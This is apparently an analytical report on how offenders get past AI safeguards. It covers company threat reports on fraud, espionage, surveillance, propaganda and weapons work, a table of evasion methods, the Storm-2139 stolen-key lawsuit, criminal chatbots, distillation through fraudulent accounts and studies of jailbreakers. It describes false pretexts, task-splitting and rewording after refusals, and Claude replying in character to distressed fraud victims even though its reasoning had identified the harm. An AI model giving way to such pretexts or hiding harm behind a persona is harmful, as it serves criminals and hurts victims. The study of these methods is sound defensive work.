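A Chinese studio with more than 20 dating apps is the clearest case of safeguards that never triggered. It advertised its service as fully human, but Claude ran about three-quarters of the profiles its American users saw. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 invented personalities exchanged messages with at least 25,000 people, who had to buy coins to keep talking. Paid workers occasionally made video calls to allay suspicion. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary role-playing app, and nothing in an individual conversation revealed the fraud. In a few conversations, some with users who were seriously ill or distressed, Claude's reasoning identified the harm, but its replies stayed in character.

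### Espionage and surveillance

One Russian-speaking group used Claude to spy on Ukrainian and European governments and on makers of military drones. Its agents monitored whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, rebuilt it until they no longer did. Anthropic found more than 20 targeted organisations and says the evidence is consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a Russian espionage group. In part of the campaign, the group infected travellers' devices through hotel Wi-Fi. Microsoft had described the same method in July 2026 under the name CaptiveCrunch, which gives this part of Anthropic's account some independent support.

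The group that included the two Chinese undergraduates targeted about 50 organisations. It also had Claude search around the clock for unknown flaws in security products, and one of its automated searches produced more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. Anthropic reports no refusals in either espionage case.

Its surveillance cases give more detail on how the safeguards performed. An Iranian operator used 16 free accounts to build software for spying on people in Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten of his openly malicious requests, but did much worse when he divided the work into small pieces that looked like ordinary web development. Claude refused to profile people or write propaganda for another Iranian operation, but often built its surveillance tools.

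In one case in China, Claude at first refused to write a police report on suppressing unrest, but after further prompting it produced guidance that named ten private citizens for the authorities to "control" through measures such as coercive interviews and monitoring their movements. A Chinese state security office used Claude for similar work over many sessions without any intervention. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards "did not perform uniformly" in these cases.

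### Influence operations

Propagandists mostly want a model to write and edit, as ordinary users do. Anthropic reported on a French advertising agency that published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages and changed its political positions to suit the customer. Most of the articles attracted little attention.

Claude objected to some political work. A Turkish company building an election-manipulation platform for Malaysia asked it for a dossier on an opposition politician, and Claude identified the document as defamation. The company negotiated softer wording and continued. The Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic had Claude grade a radio station's staff on their political loyalty. When Claude flagged the political criteria, he renamed them in neutral terms and kept using them. Claude also refused to identify real people as militants, an accusation that could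 have led security forces to act against them. The operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how an investigation into AI-written social media posts led to a fake research institute. The institute claimed to be based in Israel and ranked countries by "sovereignty" in a way that flattered Russia. The campaign seems to have reached few people.

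In October 2026 OpenAI described a more successful Russian operation, which it named Dark Clark. The operation used a fake think tank in Latin America whose local employees apparently did not know they were working for Russians. According to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*, the campaign probably led politicians in several countries to comment publicly. OpenAI rated its impact five on a six-point scale, higher than any earlier operation the company had disrupted. An Iranian operation disclosed at the same time used seven invented journalists to place almost 100 articles in real publications.

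The Russian operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports for their superiors, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them use it to produce campaign material, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). A safeguard that looks for propaganda would have had little to detect. Their main barrier was OpenAI's ban on users in Russia, which they bypassed with VPNs.

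### Weapons and planned violence

Anthropic's 2026 report describes no individual planning a shooting or a bombing. The closest cases are groups developing weapons, and Anthropic cites no court or police records to support its account of them.

A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket and worked on two longer-range missile programmes. Claude blocked many of the group's requests, but the group hid what the software was for and spread the work over many sessions. It launched a guided rocket in a field test. Within hours, its members asked Claude what had gone wrong, which suggests that the test failed. Anthropic has no evidence that the group put a working weapon into service.

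A small Russian team wrote software for a swarm of attack drones that could select targets, including people, and detonate without human approval. The team tested parts of the system on real hardware. Anthropic believes the team's members were freelancers and could not verify their claim that the Russian defence ministry had funded them.

Anthropic's five biological cases are more ambiguous, because all involve dual-use research and Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm. Its classifier blocked the chikungunya grant application. Claude Opus 5 drafted another customer's application, for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The classifier did not block that one because the work focused on weakening a virus. It also left two projects on venoms and toxins largely unhindered, because Anthropic had designed it mainly to keep novices from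 obtaining known biological weapons. These cases illustrate the difficulty of deciding what to block more than they illustrate jailbreaking.

### Do serious offenders need sophisticated jailbreaks?

The table summarises how some of these offenders got past the safeguards, as far as the companies have disclosed it.

| Operation | Motive | What happened to the safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-2002 | Extortion | Evaded with a false pretext |
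| GTG-1002 | Espionage | Evaded with a false pretext and by splitting tasks |
| ShinyHunters affiliates | Extortion | No refusal reported |
| Dating apps | Fraud | Never triggered |
| Russian spying on Ukraine | Espionage | No refusal reported |
| Iranian spyware | Surveillance | Blocked most openly malicious requests, but often missed split tasks |
| Chinese police report | Surveillance | Refused, then gave way after further prompting |
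| Malaysian election platform | Influence for hire | Refused some requests, then accepted softer wording |
| Dark Clark | Influence | No refusal reported, and little campaign material to detect |
| Yemeni rocket | Weapons | Blocked many requests, but missed others with a hidden purpose |

Lying, rewording a request and dividing up a task were enough for the people in the table. None of them is known to have used anything like the automated attacks that AISI developed against Anthropic's and OpenAI's classifiers. On this evidence, serious offenders did not need sophisticated jailbreaks for most of the crimes that companies have described.

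It may still be right for the best-protected models and subjects. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos. The offenders used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which have weaker cyber safeguards than Fable. Fable's absence is encouraging, but the model was on general sale for only about two of the nine months the report covers. An attacker with an excellent jailbreak would also be less likely to trigger an alert, so he might not appear in the report.

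Some people who met strong safeguards settled for a weaker model. A researcher working on bird flu spent weeks with Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 because Anthropic's classifiers blocked that work on its stronger models. Anthropic thinks he got limited, mostly clerical help. The platform behind the chikungunya application automatically sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse.

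Chinese AI developers have gone to more trouble. Several have collected Claude's answers on a huge scale to train their own models, a practice called distillation, and they particularly want the reasoning that Anthropic tries to hide. One systematically tested more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique. Nearly all failed, but the developer used the few that worked in a much larger campaign. A developer that can reuse a technique in millions of requests has far more reason to search this hard than a criminal who needs one ransom note. Even so, Zhipu, the company behind the GLM models, abandoned an attempt to copy Fable's cyber skills. It moved to Claude Opus 4.6 and a competitor's model because its employees thought those models had weaker safeguards.

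### What offenders do after a refusal or a ban

Users often tried again after a refusal. The Chinese police user prompted Claude again, the Malaysian platform's developers bargained over wording, and the Iranian spyware developer split his requests into smaller ones. These methods take little technical skill, and in each case the users were trying to finish a job.

Some users got around bans by switching accounts. After Anthropic closed the accounts behind the chikungunya platform in May 2026, its operator returned within days, and within weeks he was developing the platform through ordinary subscriptions under new identities. A man in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts to produce fake political news. Alibaba, which Anthropic accuses of the largest distillation campaign it has measured, switched to a second pool of fraudulent accounts when Anthropic banned the first pool of nearly 5,000.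 OpenAI says it takes action against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week over distillation, according to OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026).

Some offenders didn't need their own accounts. A French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political parties and media for a month using stolen access keys, which mixed his requests with those of legitimate customers. A ban also doesn't disable tools a user has already built. A consultant used Claude to build a system that monitors about 25 million SIM cards for Mali's intelligence service. Anthropic banned him, but the system can keep working without Claude because it runs local models on the service's own computers.

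The people in these cases all persisted, and Anthropic could record this because they came back and it recognised them. It would have little to investigate if someone gave up after one refusal, and it would mistake someone who returned under a convincing new identity for a new customer. The cases show that bans do not stop some determined users, but they do not show what share of offenders bans stop.

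### How reliable the reports are

The reports describe real offenders, but companies catch careless people more easily than careful ones. One ShinyHunters affiliate exposed his server's address and passwords, and Iranian officials told Claude their job titles. Anthropic notes that biological researchers who state a malicious aim are probably not very sophisticated.

The logs also contain boasts and errors. The Dark Clark operators asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could take credit for, even if they had nothing to do with them, and OpenAI could not confirm all their claims. According to Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns*, internal reports used misleading calculations to exaggerate the campaigns' success. Claude's false claims during GTG-1002 are a similar problem. A developer can see what an operator or a model says happened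 on a victim's network, but often needs the victim, another company or public records to confirm it.

Anthropic has an interest in how readers interpret its cases. Claude's help to extortionists embarrasses the company, so it has little reason to invent such cases. But the reports make its investigators look vigilant and its models look powerful, and they support its arguments for identity checks and vetted access. It has also accused Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, which are direct competitors. Outside corroboration is therefore valuable where it exists, as with Microsoft's report on hotel Wi-Fi or the journalists who had exposed one surveillance vendor three years before Anthropic banned its account.

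Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI reports how many people tried to misuse a model and failed. Anthropic comes closest in biology, where it searched 30 days of activity associated with hostile states' institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It gives no such count for extortion or espionage, so readers can't tell from seventeen victims in a month whether one in ten criminals gets what he wants from Claude or one in ten thousand.

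## Court records and studies of the trade in circumvention

Someone who can get past a model's safeguards can make money not only through extortion or bounties but also by selling access or finished work to people who lack the skill, the patience or an account of their own. AI companies can profit by querying a competitor's model millions of times and training their own models on the answers.

| Business | What the customer or copier gets | Where the profit comes from | Does it need a jailbreak? |
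|---|---|---|---|
| Reselling stolen access | Use of a model on somebody else's account | The account's owner pays for the computing | Only for prohibited content |
| Selling jailbroken access | A chatbot that answers prohibited requests | Customers pay more than the model costs to run | Yes, unless the model has no safeguards |
| Selling prohibited output | Finished pictures, phishing emails or malware | Buyers pay for work they can't do themselves | Often |
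| Copying by mass querying | Training data for a competing model | Copying costs less than developing the same abilities | Usually not |

### A lawsuit over stolen access

Microsoft sued ten people on 19 December 2024 for breaking into its AI service, according to CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures*. Microsoft calls the group Storm-2139. At first it knew none of their names, but in February 2025 it named four of them, who appear to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

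The service, Azure OpenAI, lets businesses use OpenAI's models on Microsoft's computers. Microsoft usually identifies a customer's software by an API key, a string of 52 random letters and numbers, and charges the customer for all use of that key. According to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), the company discovered in late July 2024 that somebody was using stolen keys to make prohibited images. The keys belonged to several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey.

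Microsoft has given two accounts of how the group got the keys. Its *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), published on the day of the amended complaint, says the group collected customer credentials from public sources. Programmers sometimes leave keys in code they publish, and thieves use software to search for them. Microsoft is more cautious in the complaint itself, where it alleges "systematic API Key theft" but says it doesn't know exactly how the group obtained all of the keys. It adds that at least one defendant had been active on a website that trades in stolen data.

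Microsoft alleges that the group wrote two programs. One let users request pictures from DALL·E, OpenAI's image generator, through a simple form instead of code. The other ran on a server between the users and Microsoft. It forwarded their requests with a stolen key attached and saved copies of the pictures. Anyone could download the form from a public web page, so customers were presumably paying for access through the stolen keys.

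### Why stolen keys weaken several safeguards at once

Classifiers on Azure OpenAI check both requests and answers for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and rate each as safe, low, medium or high. With DALL·E, the service also rewrites every request before making the picture, partly to control how it depicts public figures. Microsoft alleges that the group's software was meant to prevent this rewriting, and that it showed users when the service rejected a request for breaking the content rules. With enough rejections, users could learn what the filters missed. Ordinary customers also see when the service blocks something, so this isn't grey-box access.

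The slower safeguards depend on knowing who is using an account. Microsoft stores requests and results for up to 30 days, tracks how often and how seriously each customer breaks the rules, and has employees review flagged material. It then emails the customer, who can usually explain or fix the problem before losing access. If a thief is using the account, the warnings and any ban go to the victim, while the thief loses one key and can switch to another.

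OpenAI gave AISI's testers an artificial advantage by switching off account bans for them. Criminals with a supply of stolen keys have a similar advantage, but only until the provider notices. Microsoft says it cut off the group's access in September 2024 by cancelling and replacing the customers' keys.

Some keys are more useful to a thief than others because Microsoft lets certain trusted customers loosen the content filters and lets others with sensitive data opt out of having their requests stored. A thief with a key from a customer who had loosened the filters might not need a jailbreak. Microsoft doesn't say whether the group ever had such a key, so it is unclear how much of its success came from defeating the filters and how much from using accounts with looser filters.

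### Creators, providers and users

Microsoft divides the group into creators, who developed the tools; providers, who modified and supplied them; and users, who made the pictures. Providers often offered several levels of service at different prices. In the complaint, Microsoft treats the creators and providers as one set of six people who ran the infrastructure. It alleges that some or all of five of these people sold the group's capabilities and gave buyers detailed instructions, but the "and/or" wording doesn't specify which of the five took money.

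TechTarget's *Microsoft targets AI deepfake cybercrime network in lawsuit* describes the defendants as generating deepfakes "for payment", which suggests a trade in finished pictures, but the complaint describes a trade in access, with users making the pictures themselves. The difference affects who needs to know how to get past the filters. A seller of pictures has to do it for every order, while a seller of access can leave most of that work to the customers.

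Microsoft describes seven users. Four allegedly made intimate images of celebrities without their consent. The other three, who appear to live in Argentina, Paraguay and Denmark, got into the service unlawfully but don't seem to have made anything that broke its content rules. They may have wanted to use a good model without paying or giving their names. Microsoft alleges that the whole scheme was partly meant to save money, since the defendants avoided both licences and usage fees. Seven traced users are too few to show what most customers wanted, but the last three are a reason not to assume that everyone who buys illicit access wants prohibited content.

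The group also seems to have targeted other companies. Microsoft alleges that the Hong Kong defendant adapted the relay program for Google's cloud service, using what look like stolen Google credentials. teiss' *Microsoft sues cybercriminals for breaching Azure OpenAI platform* lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon as other apparent targets. A reseller with keys to several services can move customers to another model when a provider closes a loophole.

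### How much the sellers earned

Nobody has published a figure for what Storm-2139 earned. Microsoft gives no prices, customer numbers or revenue, though it asks the court to make the defendants hand over their profits. The dollar amounts in its complaint are not based on the sellers' earnings. Microsoft puts its loss at $5,000 or more because that is the minimum for suing under the main US computer-crime law. As an alternative to proving its actual losses, it also asks for between $200 and $2,500 for each of at least 2,500 acts of circumvention. That comes to between $500,000 and $6.25 million for each of two copyright claims.

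A victim's loss can be far larger than a seller's revenue. Suppose a reseller charges 50 people $20 a month, and together they use $10,000 worth of computing a month on a stolen key. The reseller takes in $1,000 and the key's owner is billed for $10,000, so estimating the reseller's income from the victim's bill would overstate it tenfold. The reseller still makes a good profit, and can undercut any lawful price, because he pays for almost none of the computing he sells.

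After the lawsuit became public, Microsoft's lawyers received emails from people offering information about the group, and Microsoft published some of them. One email, which gives a hint of the group's size, claimed that a relay server had more than 3,500 users and that the people running it stole keys and lied about donations. The number may be exaggerated, because Microsoft suspects that several of the emails came from members of the group who wanted to blame somebody else. Even an accurate count of users wouldn't show how many of them paid.

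### What the court has and has not decided

Microsoft filed its original complaint under seal, and the court made it public in January 2025, according to Akin Gump's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use*. The secrecy presumably kept the defendants from moving their operation before Microsoft could act. Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024) lists Michael Nachmanoff as the judge. It reports that a federal judge authorised Microsoft to seize a website that the company considered instrumental to the scheme. The court also issued a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction.

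A judge can grant orders like these if the plaintiff seems likely to win and would suffer serious harm in the meantime. The orders show that Microsoft's evidence persuaded a court to act quickly, but not that any of the four named people did what Microsoft alleges. The amended complaint is weaker evidence than sworn testimony, because Microsoft's lawyers signed it but nobody swore to the facts. It also has signs of haste. In the passage on wire fraud, Microsoft alleges that the scheme continued until at least "January 2025 DATE", where someone apparently forgot to fill in the day.

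Microsoft identified a person in Illinois who allegedly had access to the relay software, but dropped its civil claims against them in case prosecutors brought criminal charges. It can sue them again later. The Record's *Microsoft names developers behind illicit AI used in deepfake scheme* reports that Microsoft also withheld the name of someone in Florida. In February 2025, Microsoft was preparing to refer the case to law enforcement in the United States and other countries.

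The seizure frightened at least some members. They speculated online about who the unnamed defendants were, turned on one another and published personal details of Microsoft's lawyers. Microsoft considers this reaction evidence of a "powerful deterrent impact", but it is better evidence of alarm, since people can fear a lawsuit and keep selling under another name. In the complaint, Microsoft had predicted that the defendants would probably resume if they obtained more stolen keys.

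Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of its operations up to June 2026, says the seizure cut off the group's revenue but mentions no judgment, arrest or sentence in the case. The list does report arrests in Nigeria over one phishing service and prison sentences in Egypt over another, so Microsoft would probably have mentioned a conviction in this case if it knew of one. More than a year after Microsoft named the defendants, the public record contained court orders against the group's infrastructure but no known finding against any person.

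The case also differs from an attack on the strongest safeguards of 2026. It concerns a 2024 image generator and filters against sexual content, and Microsoft doesn't allege that anyone sought help with a weapon or a cyberattack. Using somebody else's account would have the same advantages with a newer model, though a newer model's classifiers might be much harder to get past.

### Criminal chatbots and what they cost

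Other sellers offer a chatbot that will supposedly answer anything. Zilong Lin and colleagues at Indiana University published the first systematic study of such products, *Malla* (2024). They searched listings on underground markets and forums, along with public platforms where anyone can post a chatbot, and found 212 examples from roughly the first year after ChatGPT's release. Only 14 were services for sale on underground markets, and the other 198 were projects on the public platforms.

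Few of the sellers seem to have built their own model. Lin and colleagues identified eight models behind the products. Some were commercial models that the sellers had jailbroken, from companies such as OpenAI, and others were open models with few or no safeguards. The researchers also collected 182 prompts that the products used to get past the commercial models' safeguards. Customers were often paying for a hidden prompt and an account to run it on.

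Subscriptions cost up to about $200 a month, and some sellers charged by the message instead. Lin and colleagues estimated that WormGPT, the best-known product, took in about $28,000 in two months. If customers paid around $100 a month, that would be about 140 subscribers at a time. This revenue is a decent income for one person, and closer to that of a small software business than a major criminal enterprise. It is less than the $35,000 that Anthropic now offers for a single universal jailbreak.

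These figures come from 2023 and are out of date. At that time, a published prompt was often enough to jailbreak a leading model, and few providers ran dedicated classifiers. The original WormGPT closed that August after journalists wrote about it, but by then the name was famous enough for other sellers to reuse.

In 2025 the security company Cato Networks examined two later products sold under the WormGPT name. Its researchers extracted the chatbots' hidden instructions and found that both ran on existing models. One used xAI's Grok, a commercial model, with instructions to ignore its usual restrictions. The other was based on Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. In February 2026 Google's threat intelligence group described a similar case, in which a toolkit advertised as a custom-built AI for criminals relied on several existing products, including Google's Gemini.

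This makes some of the products easier to stop than their advertising suggests. If a seller depends on a commercial model, the provider can disable the product for every customer at once by closing the seller's account or fixing the jailbreak. The seller may then open another account or buy a stolen key, which connects this business to the trade in access that Microsoft described. A seller who runs an open-weight model on his own computers avoids this risk, but his customers get only what that model can do, and a somewhat more skilled criminal could download the same model for free.

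Advertisements are a poor guide to quality. Sellers have a reason to exaggerate because they can charge more for a secret criminal model than for a jailbreak prompt, and buyers can't easily check the claim before they pay. Some sellers may deliver nothing. Cheated customers can complain on a forum but can't easily sue or go to the police, so the known frauds are probably a fraction of the total.

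Observed prices are more reliable than the claims around them, because a researcher can see what a seller asks and sometimes buy the product. But a price doesn't reveal the number of sales. A chatbot listed at $100 a month might have a thousand subscribers or none, and a seller who keeps cutting the price may be competing for customers or failing to find any. Listing counts have the same weakness. The 212 examples show that many people tried to supply criminal chatbots, but they are much weaker evidence of how many criminals used them, or whether those criminals got better results than they would have by giving an ordinary model a false pretext.

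### Copying a model through false accounts

The largest commercial operations that providers have described involve AI companies rather than criminals. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The average was about 670 exchanges per account, few enough that many accounts could have passed for those of busy customers.

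Anthropic alleges that the developers used the answers for distillation, which companies also do lawfully with their own models, usually to make smaller and cheaper versions. Distilling another company's model appeals to a competitor because that company has already paid for the research, the expert graders and the failed experiments. The copier pays for accounts and usage, and gets worked examples of whatever the better model does well. Even an expensive campaign can cost less than developing the same abilities independently.

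Most of this activity is evasion of access rules more than jailbreaking. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China and forbids customers to use its answers to train competing models. The requests broke these rules because of who made them and what they did with the answers. But a request to write a program or solve a mathematics problem is harmless, and Claude would answer it for anyone. Even a very good content classifier can't detect this kind of violation, so the provider has to look for connections between accounts.

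Copying comes closer to jailbreaking when a developer tries to extract the reasoning that Anthropic hides, as in the campaign that tested more than 12,000 techniques, because Claude is supposed to withhold that reasoning from every user.

Anyone who needs thousands of false identities can turn to an older trade in fraudulent accounts. Microsoft says that a group in Vietnam called Storm-1152 created about 750 million fraudulent Microsoft accounts and sold them, along with tools for defeating identity checks. The business brought in millions of dollars. Revenue of $7.5 million, for example, would be only a cent per account. Accounts with an AI provider probably cost more, since many require a phone number or a means of payment, but they may still be cheap enough that banning them one at a time does little against a well-funded buyer. Taking away the seller's infrastructure can do more. Microsoft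 reports that fraudulent sign-ups fell by about 60% after it acted against Storm-1152.

No court has tested Anthropic's claims about copying. Anthropic can count accounts and exchanges on its own systems, but it has to infer who controlled the accounts and can't directly observe what another company did with the answers. The scale of the querying is therefore better established than its value to the copiers. Nobody outside those companies knows how much worse their models would have been without Claude's answers.

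## Interviews and studies of jailbreaking communities

In interviews and surveys, researchers can ask people why they wanted to get past a model's safeguards, information that court files and company reports seldom include. Most of those who answer talk about curiosity and fun.

### The first jailbreakers

People began posting jailbreaks online soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 of them that December and the following January. The researchers approached the people who were most active in online discussions, then asked each interviewee to suggest others. This method suits a group with no membership list, but it tends to find people who know one another and may think alike. The interviewees included professors, software engineers, an artist, a penetration tester and someone who handled inventory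 at a cannabis farm. Nearly all were men. The researchers approached twelve people who were not, and only four agreed to talk.

The study uses grounded theory, a method in which researchers build an explanation from what participants tell them instead of testing a hypothesis. Inie and colleagues asked open questions and had participants demonstrate attacks on screen. They then attached 265 labels to more than 2,000 passages from almost 27 hours of recordings, sorted the labels into 16 categories and worked out how the categories were related. The last interviews added little new information. One interviewee joined the team and helped label the transcripts, which brought in inside knowledge but also gave him a say in how the study described a group he belonged to.

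Most participants attacked models in their own time because they enjoyed it. One said, "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" Another described falling into a trance of trial and error and spending an hour or two on something he hadn't meant to try. Some played games with a fixed goal, such as getting a drug recipe, and one challenged friends and family to join in. Others made art from the results.

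Many participants were also worried about AI. One wanted the public to see that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not have his systems under control. Participants also mentioned money and reputation. Some tested models for a living or did related research, and one hoped his hobby would get him a job. Another mentioned a post about ChatGPT that 100,000 people had seen.

Inie and colleagues call all of this "red teaming", although much of it was unauthorised, and describe it as non-malicious. That is partly true by definition, because they studied people who shared their methods openly, which excluded anyone who kept a jailbreak secret in order to commit a crime. The researchers also accept that participants were unlikely to confess to anything illegal. Participants had their own ideas of harm, and most were more concerned about security flaws than about the offensive language that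 made headlines. Someone can therefore sincerely deny malice and still get a model to produce what its developer prohibits.

The study shows that these motives exist but not how common they are, because Inie and colleagues deliberately avoided counting them. The hobbyists it describes also attacked much easier targets than protected frontier models. Most estimated that an attack took them between 15 minutes and an afternoon, while the four people who fully broke Anthropic's original classifiers reported an average of 27 hours. People motivated by curiosity may not persist that long.

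### How many ordinary users try

Far more people have tried to get past a chatbot's refusal than have posted a jailbreak. Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, screened 3,270 UK adults in June and July 2024 and analysed answers from 906 who used a chatbot at least once a week. Of these, 231 (25%, or 28% of the 834 who answered the question about refusals) had tried to make a chatbot produce something it had refused. About 36% of the adults screened were weekly users, so roughly one UK adult in eleven had tried.

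Of the 338 people who had met a refusal and answered the follow-up question, about two-thirds had tried to get past one, 114 of them once and 117 several times. But Grosse and Ebert define jailbreaking as any attempt to overcome a system's built-in limits, so rewording a harmless question could count. They didn't measure whether the attempts worked. The survey also doesn't show how long anyone persisted with a single request, because "several times" could mean one quick try on each of several occasions.

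The 231 people chose three reasons about equally often: 121 chose entertainment, 129 exploring what the chatbot could do, and 120 wanting specific information, with 103 choosing more than one. These counts are little evidence about financial or malicious motives, because the questionnaire listed only these three reasons and left a space for others. Of the two people who used the space, one was writing a book with a gory scene and the other thought the chatbot had misunderstood an innocent request. "Specific information" could cover anything from the answer to a medical question to instructions for a burglary.

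Jailbreaking was more common among men and among people who considered themselves knowledgeable about chatbots. But when Grosse and Ebert put these and other traits into a statistical model, it could not predict who would jailbreak. They wonder whether most of what they found would be better described as "exploring a new technology".

### What people shared, and how long it lasted

In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied prompts rather than the people behind them. They collected 15,140 prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023 from 14 sources, including Reddit forums, Discord servers and websites that collect prompts. They counted 1,405 as jailbreaks, mostly because users had tagged them as such. Three people checked a sample of 400 prompts and almost always agreed on which were jailbreaks.

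Of the 803 accounts that shared a jailbreak, 632 did so only once. Only 28 accounts shared jailbreaks over more than 100 days, and together they posted about 250 prompts. The most prolific account posted 36 over about eight months and switched to newer models as they came out. Most members of these communities posted no jailbreaks. One Reddit forum devoted to jailbreaking had about 13,500 members, but the jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues found there came from only 183 accounts.

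Shen and colleagues also report 131 jailbreak "communities", which are groups of similarly worded prompts, not people. They used software to compare every pair of prompts and group those whose text overlapped enough. The 11 largest groups differed greatly from the rest.

| | 120 smaller groups | 11 largest groups |
|---|---:|---:|
| Prompts in each group | Fewer than 9 | 9 or more |
| Average number of places where they appeared | 2 | 7 |
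| Average number of accounts sharing them | 2 | 24 |
| Average time over which they appeared | 42 days | 208 days |

Shen and colleagues think effective prompts spread further because people copy and modify them. The times in the table show how long people kept posting variants, not how long any one prompt worked. People posted prompts from the oldest large group from January to October 2023, then stopped, possibly because OpenAI had learned to block them. When OpenAI updated ChatGPT in November 2023, the success rate fell below 10% for about 71% of the prompts tested. But the most effective prompts still succeeded 48% of the time after the update, and 86% of the time once the researchers had changed a tenth of the words.

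These success rates and lifespans date from 2023 and probably don't apply to the best-protected models today. Effort may still be divided as unequally, since that depends more on how people behave in online groups than on any particular model. The study can't explain why the 28 accounts persisted, because an account's posts don't show whether its owner was paid or what the owner did with the answers.

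### Obsession, recognition and dislike of the rules

David McCarthy, a 34-year-old in San José, California, runs a group where nearly 9,000 jailbreakers exchange techniques, according to To Vima's *Ποιοι είναι οι AI jailbreakers* (2026), a Greek article that draws on interviews in The Guardian. He spends most of his time in his apartment trying to break models from Google, Meta, xAI and OpenAI, and calls it a constant obsession that he loves.

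Valen Tagliabue, who has a background in psychology, made jailbreaking his work. He won HackAPrompt, a contest that 30,000 people entered within a year, and spent much of 2025 testing Claude with Anthropic. He specialises in manipulating models emotionally, for instance with flattery or threats, and reports what he finds to the developer. After one success he felt euphoric, but the next day he was in tears over the hours he had spent manipulating something that answered him, according to LiFO's *«Βλέπω ό,τι χειρότερο έχει γεννήσει η ανθρωπότητα»*. He says he does it mainly to make AI safer, not for the money. That may well be true, but he can't easily prove it because he earns money from the work.

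People who publish jailbreaks under a pseudonym can still build a reputation under that name, and a claim can attract attention before anyone has settled whether it matters. Jailbreakers claimed to have found bypasses for Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic disputed one of them. The claims drew enough attention that Wilson (2026) asked in a podcast, *The state of the art in AI model jailbreaks*, whether the bypasses threatened American security.

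Other users resent the rules. *User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms* (2025) examines comments from users of Sora, OpenAI's video generator, who complained that it blocked innocent videos without explanation, changed its rules from one day to the next and gave them no way to appeal. Many objected more to the secrecy of the moderation than to the moderation itself. They treated the restrictions as puzzles to solve, but also criticised one another for uses they considered unethical. Clearer explanations and a right of appeal might satisfy some of these users, although explaining each block in detail would also help people trying to get around it.

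Demand for sexual material is harder to measure because users can often meet it without a jailbreak, for example by moving to a service with looser rules. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about intimate role-play on the chatbot service Character.AI, includes discussions of moving to other platforms and of tools users had built to make the move easier. At least one prompt in Shen and colleagues' collection seems to have had a sexual purpose. When they used it to request campaign emails, ChatGPT refused, saying that its sole purpose was to satisfy men's desires.

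People can find output amusing even when it is harmful. *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025) examines online communities for users of companion chatbots. Humour and entertainment was the largest theme in responses to harmful output, at more than a quarter of all topics. When one user posted a chatbot's sexual fantasy about a minor, the most popular replies praised the app or joked about it. The study doesn't establish that anyone had used a jailbreak to get such output.

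None of these studies interviewed people who make intimate images of others without consent. Microsoft's complaint doesn't show whether the four Storm-2139 users accused of making such images wanted money, sexual gratification, revenge or the approval of other users.

### From a hobbyist to a criminal

A hobbyist who posts a jailbreak has no control over who copies it. In 2023, new jailbreaks usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached prompt-collection websites an average of 23 days later. From September that year, about three-quarters of the new jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues found came from these websites. Some users had begun to package a prompt with a model, so that a visitor could use the combination without knowing how it worked.

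Some groups tried to keep their methods private. One family of prompts took 109 days to get from Discord to the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit, because members had asked one another not to post it where developers might notice. Secrecy keeps a method away from outsiders, including criminals, but it also leaves the flaw unfixed, so everyone in the group can still use it.

The route has since become more commercial. Open Measures, which tracks threats across online platforms, found that people discover jailbreaks on 4chan, develop them together on Discord and sell them on Telegram, according to IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares*. Buyers may not need any skill. Todd's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* describes a subscription chatbot marketed to criminals that resells jailbroken access to Grok. Investigators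 can follow a method from site to site more easily than they can link it to a crime, because offenders have no reason to record where they found it.

Novices could sometimes jailbreak models without buying anything. In *Don't Listen To Me*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) had 92 people with different levels of expertise write jailbreaks. According to Inie and colleagues, people without technical training could succeed, though those who rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking highly tended to do better. Published methods therefore probably saved many offenders some effort against the models of that time, rather than enabling something they could never have done themselves. They would make more difference against a model that takes an expert days to break.

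Publication helps defenders as well. Professional red teamers told Inie and colleagues that they had built their own collections of methods from Twitter posts, and participants saw developers close loopholes from one week to the next. One participant thought prompt injection had to be publicised because nobody could fix it and companies needed to know which products not to build. Only one participant recalled a complaint about publishing jailbreaks, from someone who thought he was making them fashionable. Whether publication does more good than harm depends largely on whether the developer can fix the flaw before criminals use it, and hobbyists can rarely know that in advance.

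### Whether money and malice explain persistence

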